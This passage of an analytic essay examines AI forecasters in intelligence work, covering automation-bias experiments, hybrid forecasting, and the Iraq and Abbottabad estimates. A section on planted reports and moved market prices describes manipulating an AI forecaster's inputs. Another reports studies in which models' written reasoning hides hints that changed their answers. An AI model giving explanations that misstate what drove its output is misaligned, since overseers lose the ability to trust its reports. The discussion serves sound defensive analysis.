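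Confidence in one's own judgment, as well as distrust of machines, helps explain such behaviour. In another of the experiments, people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88 percent chose the algorithm, but only 66 percent chose it over their own estimate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which assesses overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, suggests that confidence in one's own judgment is common in the profession.

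An analyst who gives a machine's forecast somewhat less weight than it deserves can still get most of the benefit, as long as she doesn't nearly ignore it. Suppose she and the machine are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If she gives the machine a weight of *w*, her expected squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*² times what it would be alone. The ideal weight of 0.5 halves this error. A weight of 0.3 achieves 84 percent of that improvement, while a weight of 0.1 achieves only 36 percent.

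### Aircraft, cadets and automation bias

The best-known security experiment on automation bias used a much simpler task than forecasting. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

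People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching peaked at 25 percent for this group, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had done well in practice were also less likely to switch. The experiment randomly made the advice right or wrong, so switching was not necessarily a mistake, and these figures mostly show who was willing to follow the advice.

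In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table covers the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
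| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all AI-advised decisions | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all AI-advised decisions | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public sample to follow the machine when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They also took the survey three years later than the public sample, which came from nine countries.

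The last row, the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, is misleading. About half of the advice was right, so a rejection rate of 45 percent of all decisions would mean that people turned down roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it cannot show that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

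Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, so the label made cadets switch more often without making them more accurate. An agency's approval of an AI forecaster could have the same effect if the testing had not covered the kind of question being asked.

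Neither study measured errors of omission, which may matter more to an analyst responsible for warnings. If a system puts the chance of a coup at 2 percent every morning, she has little reason to review the evidence herself.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA had already tested what happens when forecasters see a machine's prediction. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system built for the agency's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. From April to November 2019, paid online workers forecast 398 questions on subjects such as elections, exchange rates and disease outbreaks. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024) reports that a second system, MATRICS, also gave people machine guidance before combining the forecasts.

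One group of SAGE users saw charts of past data when available. A second group also saw forecasts from statistical models, and a third could choose among more models and adjust them. A control group on a different website saw neither charts nor models. The scores in the table account for each question's difficulty, and lower scores are better.

| What forecasters saw | Median score | Score at the border of the best quarter |
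|---|---|---|
| Neither charts nor models | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model forecasts | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable models | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Model forecasts helped skilled forecasters beat the control group, but the typical forecaster who saw them still did worse than the typical member of the control group. The difference in websites may explain some of this. Earlier research on algorithm aversion had found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify it. Users in this competition could adjust the models, but they rarely did, and they did not become more accurate.

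SAGE as a whole did better than its typical user. Its best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.153, against 0.170 for the best control method (both are half the published figures, to match the scale used here). Most of the improvement came from having more people and a better formula for combining their forecasts. Adding the models' own forecasts at the end accounted for only about 3 percent of the improvement. The models may also have helped indirectly, since combined forecasts from people who saw the models' forecasts were 6 percent better than those from people who did not, but that difference was not statistically significant.

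The competition also showed how hard it is to know when to overrule a machine. The best statistical model and the best combination of human forecasts were about equally accurate on average, but they did well on different questions. Benjamin and colleagues looked for features of a question that would predict whether the model or the humans would do better, and found no clear ones. Late in the competition, a program trained on the results could identify bad model forecasts only moderately well, with a discrimination score of 0.69, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

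Faulty data caused most of the model's worst forecasts. Some sources, for example, changed their historical figures when they published new ones. A forecaster who saw only the probability would have struggled to detect the fault, and the researchers often had to reconstruct a data series by hand to find it. So an analyst told to follow the model unless there is good reason not to still has the difficult task of recognizing when there is one.

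### Help from language models

The models in the 2019 competition mostly extended past trends and could not discuss questions. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested language-model assistants that people could talk to. They gave 991 people six forecasting questions and one of three assistants. The first was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. The second was made deliberately poor by instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The third was a weaker model that gave no probabilities.

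The good and the poor forecasting assistants both made people roughly a quarter more accurate than a third assistant did. This result is fragile because it depends heavily on one question that produced extreme results. Without that question, the good assistant's advantage rose to about 40 percent, while the poor one's stayed just under 30 percent.

Encouragingly, the assistant was still useful when given bad instructions, but this does not show that people could tell good advice from bad. The participants were ordinary members of the public, whose forecasts had plenty of room for improvement. An experienced analyst who gave the badly instructed assistant as much weight might have become less accurate.

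### A person, a machine and a tiebreaker

Another approach is to hide the machine's answer from people until they have given their own. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule in which a person and a machine each answer yes or no independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

Suppose each person is right 70 percent of the time and the machine 80 percent, with independent errors. The rule gives the right answer when the first person and the machine are both right, or when only one of them is and the second person takes that side:

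(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.826

A majority vote of three people would be right 78.4 percent of the time, so the rule is more accurate than either the vote or the machine. But if the machine improves to 90 percent, the rule reaches only 86.8 percent, because the people now make the result less accurate than the machine alone.

Berger and colleagues found this with real data when they reanalysed 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, using forecasters who had not seen any model's prediction. The rule beat a three-person majority by about ten percentage points and needed 28 percent fewer human judgments, but the machine alone did better than the rule. The machine also did better in the other five datasets, which included a comparison between a 2024 language model and members of the public on ForecastBench.

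An agency could still prefer the rule because a person approves every answer, but it would need to change the cutoff. The researchers set the cutoff for people at 50 percent, so an analyst who gives an attack a 5 percent chance and one who gives it 45 percent have both answered "no". If the machine's answer is also "no", nobody takes a second look. For warnings of attack, a cutoff of 10 percent might make more sense, though it would create more disagreements to settle.

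### Do numbers look too certain?

Opponents of numerical estimates have argued since Kent's time that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. If they are right, a machine's 63 percent should be especially persuasive, because software did calculate it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested the general objection in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* by giving national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the chances expressed in either words or numbers. Those given numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information, the opposite of what opponents would expect.

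The objection had more support when participants made the estimates themselves. Using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate participants. Numbers therefore seem more dangerous to people who write estimates than to people who read them. A well-calibrated machine could reduce this overconfidence, but an analyst who overrules it has to supply her own number and runs the same risk. In the experiments, no one told readers that the probabilities came from software, so the results do not show whether readers would trust a number more because a machine produced it.

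A 2026 essay in the CIA's journal warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and those with heavy workloads may accept them uncritically. *Judgment Under Tempo*, a 2026 essay in the same journal by Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms that reward speed and easy reading gradually make restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. Neither essay reports an experiment, but their concern is plausible because accepting a forecast is quicker than checking it.

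Relying on a forecast can also have a drawback when the forecast is right. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares delegating a forecast to having a language model write one's essay, because the result may be excellent but the person who asked for it has not thought the problem through. He notes that Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An analyst who only reads forecasts may miss that benefit and be less prepared when a minister asks her a question the forecasts do not cover.

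### When a good average misleads

An analyst who trusts a system exactly as much as its average score warrants can still go wrong, because the average covers many kinds of question and officials ask for forecasts mainly when they are worried. Suppose that 95 of 100 test questions are routine, with an average Brier score of 0.08, and five concern sudden breaks with the past, with an average of 0.50. The overall score is 0.101, which would have beaten the superforecasters' median of 0.111 on ForecastBench in 2024. If half of the officials' questions concern sudden breaks, the same system will score 0.29, worse than answering 50 percent every time.

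"As good as a superforecaster" can also sound more impressive than it is. Harford points out that superforecasters then scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's index, the score someone would get by giving about a 69 percent chance to each of a series of events that all happened. That is much better than guessing but far from certainty.

Rare events are the hardest case, because even a good record is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate. Suppose a system gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 separate dangers and none of them occurs. If the true rate were 2 percent, there would still be a 13 percent chance that none occurred (0.98¹⁰⁰), and if it were 3 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance. For a surprise attack, the difference between 1 and 3 percent could decide whether a government spends money on defences.

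Benjamin and colleagues note that statistical methods also do badly when conditions have changed in ways the data do not reflect. Language models can use written accounts of the new conditions, if there are any.

### Planted reports and moved prices

Unlike most benchmark questions, an intelligence agency's questions give people a reason to deceive the forecaster. A foreign government that knows or guesses that the agency uses an AI forecaster can try to manipulate what the forecaster reads.

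Suppose a system starts with a 10 percent chance that a country will attack, and five websites report that its reserves are mobilising. If the system treats the reports as independent, and each as twice as likely to appear before an attack as otherwise, it will raise the probability to 78 percent. If all five repeat one planted story, the system should count it at most once. Counting it once would give 18 percent, and a system that detected the deception would give it no weight. A government preparing an attack could use the same trick to lower the estimate, by filling the local press with stories about soldiers going home on leave.

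Deception of this kind is much older than computers, and human analysts fall for it too. A commercial language model makes it easier to rehearse, because the adversary can rent the same model, feed it different stories and see which one changes the probability most. The rented model might behave much like the agency's own system, though not exactly like it.

An adversary could also manipulate a forecast through market prices. In tests by Alur and colleagues, the best forecasts on busy markets gave about two-thirds of the weight to the market price and a third to their AI system. With those weights, an adversary who pushes a price from 30 percent to 15 lowers the combined forecast by ten percentage points. Keeping a price false is difficult in a busy market because other traders have an incentive to bet against it, which corrects it. In a market with few traders it could be cheap, and the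 false price only has to last until the agency runs its forecast. Running the system with and without the price would at least show how much the forecast depends on it.

### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

The easiest safeguard is to have the analyst record her own estimate before she sees the machine's. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people decided first and could then revise after seeing AI advice, which was meant to reduce both overreliance and underreliance. Recording her estimate first also preserves what the analyst knows independently, which is lost if she starts from the machine's number.

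The security professionals and the cadets also answered before they saw any advice, and both groups mostly kept their first answers. This suggests that recording an estimate first protects against automation bias partly by making people stubborn. The low rates of automation bias in these experiments may therefore not apply to a drafting tool that shows its probability before the user has made an estimate.

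Combining the analyst's estimate with the machine's in a formula would limit the analyst's stubbornness. If the analyst estimated 60 percent and the machine 30, the agency would publish both figures and a weighted average, with the machine's weight depending on its record on similar questions. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to estimate how much people trust a machine and notes that they often underuse it. A fixed weight leaves less room for underuse, but it doesn't account for a report that the analyst has just received and the machine has never seen. She would need a way to override the formula and explain why.

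There is some evidence that training helps. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, some participants took about half an hour of cartoon lessons that explained how the models worked and warned against trusting them too much or too little. They became clearly more accurate than participants who read popular articles about forecasting instead. But the lessons also taught probability, so the result does not show how much the advice about trust contributed.

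Explanations are less dependable. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that work best prompt people to check the software's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Analysts therefore still need sources they can open, even when a probability comes with a well-written explanation.

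If an agency stores each analyst's first estimate, the machine's estimate and her final estimate, it can also use the formula from the experiment by Logg and colleagues to calculate how much weight she gives the machine. A weight near 0 across a hundred forecasts would suggest that she ignores the machine, and a weight near 1 would suggest that she copies it.

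## How a machine's probability can be challenged

An analyst who distrusts a machine's estimate of 70 percent can ignore it, but to challenge it she has to show someone else what is wrong with it. American agencies have several procedures for such disagreements, though they designed them for estimates written by people.

### How agencies disagree now

The best-known procedure is the footnote. The agencies that prepare a National Intelligence Estimate try to reach a joint conclusion, and an agency that still has a reservation at the end can "take a footnote". Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, explained this to reporters in the White House's *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice* (2003). A footnote can run to several paragraphs.

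Other procedures apply even when no agency objects. Under ICD 203, analysts should assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. Red teams are assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The CIA had a unit for alternative analysis, the Red Cell, immediately after the September 11 attacks, according to The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026).

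An analyst may take a complaint straight to the ombuds at ODNI if she thinks her own agency's procedures won't keep it confidential. The directive lets the ombuds arbitrate and make recommendations, but gives the ombuds no power to change a report. In ODNI's 2021–22 survey, 87 percent of respondents across the intelligence community felt able to uphold the directive's principles, and 83 percent said their agency encouraged people to raise concerns. The survey predates the dismissals of 2025, and people who fear reprisals may not answer candidly.

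Congress usually checks analysis after the fact. Thomas Fingar, who ran analysis at ODNI from 2005 to 2008, writes in *From Mandate to Results* (2024) that his office sent Congress a single combined report on analytic quality and told each agency privately about its own faults. This avoided humiliating anyone, and several agencies accepted help as a result. But Congress could not tell from the report which agency's estimates most needed a challenge.

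### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented. In the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), it accepted that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but said the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to acquire them.

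Much of the dispute was about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. INR thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, and it relied on technical experts at the Energy Department, who considered the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges. The Energy Department itself doubted that the tubes were for a nuclear programme but agreed with most agencies that Iraq was rebuilding one.

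The footnote procedure worked as designed. A note beside the main nuclear judgment directed readers to INR's view at the end of the summary. INR's doubts about a second claim, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, were harder to find. The claim was on page 24 of the estimate, and INR's description of it as "highly dubious" was on page 84, in an annex about the tubes. In January 2003 President Bush told the country that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. Reporters later asked how he and Rice could have been unaware of INR's doubts. An unnamed official replied that the two "did not read footnotes in a 90-page document", in the White House's *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003).

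The dissent about the tubes was in the summary, so bad placement cannot explain why it had so little effect. The official gave two reasons for discounting INR's view. The first was that the agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, which was a fair reason for caution about reassuring estimates. The second was that INR was only "one of six agencies", but agreement among the other five is much weaker evidence if they all relied on the same reports.

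The dissent may have had more effect on Secretary of State Colin Powell, whose staff had written it. A week after Bush's speech, Powell left the uranium claim out of his presentation to the United Nations. When reporters asked Rice why, she reminded them that the doubts had come from Powell's own bureau.

Other readers were less likely to hear about the dissent, or less interested in it. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that the public version of the estimate omitted the nuclear dissents and used phrases such as "most analysts assess". Senators could read the classified version before they voted on the war. In a later survey by The Hill, *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read it, and the offices of 38 said they had not read it in full or could not recall.

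Neither side gave a percentage. INR wrote that it was "unable to predict" when Iraq could acquire a weapon, so readers could not tell whether it thought the majority was slightly overconfident or badly wrong. Percentages would have shown readers how large the disagreement was, but only if they read as far as the dissent.

### The Abbottabad probabilities

In the spring of 2011, President Obama heard conflicting percentages for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and he found the disagreement confusing. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95 percent. Most people at one meeting put it at about 80 percent, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60, and a red team put it at 40 or even 30. After the raid, Obama called it "a 55-45 situation" in a television interview, which WUSF (2014) replayed.

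How should he have combined the numbers? Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, begin with a simple lottery. One urn contains 40 percent red marbles and another 80 percent, and a player draws from one without knowing which it is. The chance of drawing red is 60 percent, the average of the two. Anyone who gives a lower figure is treating the first urn as more likely without a reason. By the same logic, a president who finds estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent equally credible should average them:

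(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 ≈ 69 percent

However, the estimates were not equally credible. The red team had been told to be sceptical, so its figure deserved less weight, and leaving it out would raise the average to 78. The team leader's closeness to the hunt might also have biased the estimate of 95. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to decide how much weight each estimate deserves before they brief a president, perhaps by appointing a "synthesizer" to judge how plausible each one is.

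Averaging also assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. If they have not, the average is usually too cautious, which is one reason the Good Judgment Project extremized its forecasts. Morell said that the officials in this debate had all seen the same evidence, and that they differed because of their past experience. (His own included the mistaken estimate on Iraq.)

Under this approach, analysts would have given Obama one probability and one statement of how much it might change. For example, they might have told him that there was a 70 percent chance bin Laden was at the compound, and that over the next month they had a 35 percent chance of confirming it, a 15 percent chance of ruling it out and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing.

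*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes the article's claim that Obama put the odds at about 50/50. According to the essay, he meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. He explained on television that "we could not say definitively", which fits this reading. This reading weakens the charge that he gave the low estimates too much weight, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

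A single figure of 69 percent would have been clearer, but it would have given Obama nothing to question. With the separate estimates, he could ask why the head of the hunt was so sure and what the red team doubted. A briefing could easily include both, with the combined figure first. AI forecasters that average many runs raise the same problem, and a challenger can use the separate runs only if someone saves them.

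### What a challenger needs

INR could dispute the claim about the tubes because it knew the evidence behind it, including how Iraq had tested the tubes and how little Iraq had done to hide the purchase. If a machine had given only a 75 percent probability that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, INR could not have challenged the estimate in this way.

A challenger first needs the exact wording of the question. The Energy Department agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but sided with INR in doubting that the tubes were for centrifuges. An agency that asked a machine only about the programme would have missed the disagreement about the tubes, so a challenger should also be able to ask the machine her own questions.

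An analyst who wants to challenge a machine's probability needs the sources behind it. McMahon argues that an AI tool must cite its documents so that an analyst can recreate its findings, and must distinguish facts from interpretations of them. In his example, a surveillance report records that a driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should label "He drove evasively" as an interpretation of those facts.

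With a machine, a challenger can go further and remove a source to see how the estimate changes. The Iraq estimate included a foreign service's report that Niger planned to send uranium to Iraq, and documents behind the report turned out to be forged. Suppose a system gives the broader nuclear judgment a probability of 75 percent with the report and 73 percent without it. The forgery would then hardly matter to that judgment. If the probability fell to 50 percent, the report would deserve close scrutiny.

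This test requires repeat runs, because a language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If she runs the system *n* times with the report and *n* times without it, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

12 × √(2 / *n*)

With one run of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 17 points, so by the usual two-standard-error rule even a fall from 75 to 50 could be chance. Ten runs of each kind are enough to detect a change of about 11 points, and a hundred are enough to detect one of about 3.4. All the runs must use the same model version, or the comparison will also include differences between versions.

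A reader needs to know a model's prompt for the same reason she needed to know the red team's instructions. She can discount a low estimate from people who were told to be sceptical only if she knows about that instruction. A model's estimate calls for a similar discount if the prompt made it "give particular weight to worst cases".

The system's record on similar questions can support a challenge even when nobody understands how the system works. If it gave 100 comparable events a 70 percent chance and only half of them happened, that is a strong argument against its next estimate of 70 percent. For nuclear programmes, though, an agency may never have 100 comparable cases with known answers.

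One proposal would require analysts to explain their departures from crowd forecasts. If an agency extended that requirement to machine-generated probabilities, it would be unfair unless the agency also gave analysts the means to investigate the machine's figure.

### When the explanation did not produce the number

An AI forecaster can supply a fluent explanation with every estimate. McMahon wants agencies to adopt standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of which requires explanations to reflect correctly how a system produced its output. A forecaster's explanation can fail this test if the system averages several runs and then recalibrates the result, as Bridgewater's does. The final number then comes from a formula, and it may differ from the estimate that was explained in any of the runs.

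The explanation from a single run can also mislead. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. In the other cases, a reader of the reasoning would not have known that the hint had changed the answer.

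In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found a similar fault without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models answered yes to both or no to both and gave plausible reasons each time. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The models in both studies are now old, and neither study concerned forecasting, so an agency would have to measure the problem in its own system.

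In a forecast, the unmentioned hint could be a market price. If a model copied the price and then wrote three paragraphs about the history of ceasefires, an analyst would waste her time disputing the history and would learn more by running the question without the price. She could also ask for the chance that the ceasefire will collapse and, separately, the chance that it will hold. If the answers average 63 and 52 percent, they add up to 115 percent instead of 100, so at least one set of reasons does not support its number.

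A machine's written reasons may not show what produced its estimate, but reviewers can still check the claims in them. If a rationale cites a troop movement that never happened, the error is worth knowing about even if it didn't affect the estimate. Human analysts may also be wrong about what persuaded them, but reviewers can remove a fact from a machine's input and ask again, which they can't do with an analyst's memory.

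### Ten opinions from one model

A second opinion is a natural way to challenge an estimate. It is less useful when both opinions come from the same model. Suppose *n* agencies each produce an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is

(1 / *n*²) × [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*]

Only the second part shrinks as more agencies join. The table shows how much of a single estimate's variance remains after averaging.

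| Estimates averaged | No correlation | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 90% |

If agencies share some reports but employ different experts, their estimates might have a correlation of 0.3. Ten such estimates are worth about as much as 2.7 independent ones. If all ten agencies consult one model and mostly accept its answer, the correlation might be 0.9. Their estimates are then worth about as much as 1.1 independent ones, so a president who heard all ten agree would have little more evidence than one agency could provide.

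Intelligence agencies shared errors before AI. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee accused the CIA's leadership of "group-think" over Iraq, according to NNBW's *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence*. A shared model could still improve accuracy. If its error variance were a third of a typical agency's, the average of ten nearly identical estimates would have 0.91 ÷ 3, or 30 percent, of that agency's variance, compared with 37 percent if the ten agencies worked without the model. Officials would get a more accurate estimate, but agreement among the agencies would no longer be much evidence that it was right.

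Buying models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

INR's dissent was valuable because the Energy Department employed people who understood centrifuges. An agency that relied on a shared model and let such experts go could still dissent in a footnote, but it would have little to say. At least one office should therefore reach its own estimate before it sees the model's.

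### Is a machine easier to question than a senior analyst?

Machines may well make estimates easier to challenge. A junior analyst may hesitate to tell the head of a ten-year manhunt that he is too confident, but she can question software without damaging her career. She can also change its assumptions one at a time. For example, part of the evidence that bin Laden was in Abbottabad was a phone call in which his suspected former courier said he was "with the same people as before". Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that the chance of finding bin Laden might have been about 80 percent if analysts had understood the call correctly and about 40 percent if they had not. A machine can run the whole analysis without the call, whereas people who had spent months on the case could only imagine never having heard of it.

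A machine can readily revise its estimate, which is a real advantage over both senior analysts and the old crowd platforms. This fits Zlotnick's recommendation to run the CIA's Bayesian calculations several times with different ratings. But a model may change its estimate simply because someone objected. To test for this, the challenger can raise an equally confident objection from the opposite side. If the estimate moves just as far the other way, neither change is meaningful.

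A person also still has to argue for a dissenting view. A machine can list the best arguments against the majority in seconds, but it will not take them to the secretary of state or raise them again after somebody ignores them. And only people with access to the system can question it easily. If the CIA runs the forecasting system and INR receives only the final figure, INR is worse off than it was in 2002, when it could at least argue with the CIA's analysts about Iraq's aluminum tubes.

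### Challenges from outside

Few people outside the executive branch can contest a classified estimate before officials act on it. Members of Congress are in the best position to do so, but the Iraq case shows that they may make little use of that position. The Senate committee's detailed criticism came more than a year after the invasion. The committee concluded that the agencies had overstated their main claims about Iraq's weapons or lacked the intelligence to support them.

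Everyone else has to wait for declassification. The White House released the summary with INR's dissent in July 2003, four months after the war began. The CIA released the full estimate in 2004 after a freedom of information request, but blacked out nearly all of it. According to *The CIA Just Declassified the Document That Supposedly Justified the Iraq Invasion*, a fuller version appeared only years later, after John Greenewald, who runs an archive of declassified documents, asked for a new review.

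AI forecasters could make oversight faster. Intelligence committee staff with security clearances could rerun an estimate in a secure room, remove a doubtful source and see the effect the same day. They would need access to the system and its track record for each type of question, rather than a single combined score like the combined report that Fingar's office sent to Congress.

Outside forecasters could also publish rival estimates if an agency released its questions. Suppose the agency's system gives 70 percent and the outside forecasts average 30 percent. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency has made a mistake or has secret evidence. Overseers could find out by running the system on public material alone. If it then gives about 30 percent, the secret reports account for the gap, and the overseers should examine them. If it still gives 70 percent, secret evidence does not explain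 the gap, and the agency has to explain why its system disagrees with the outside forecasters about the same public facts.

This could work for questions that everybody already knows an agency is asking, such as whether China will blockade Taiwan. It could not have worked for Abbottabad, because publishing the question would have warned bin Laden to leave.
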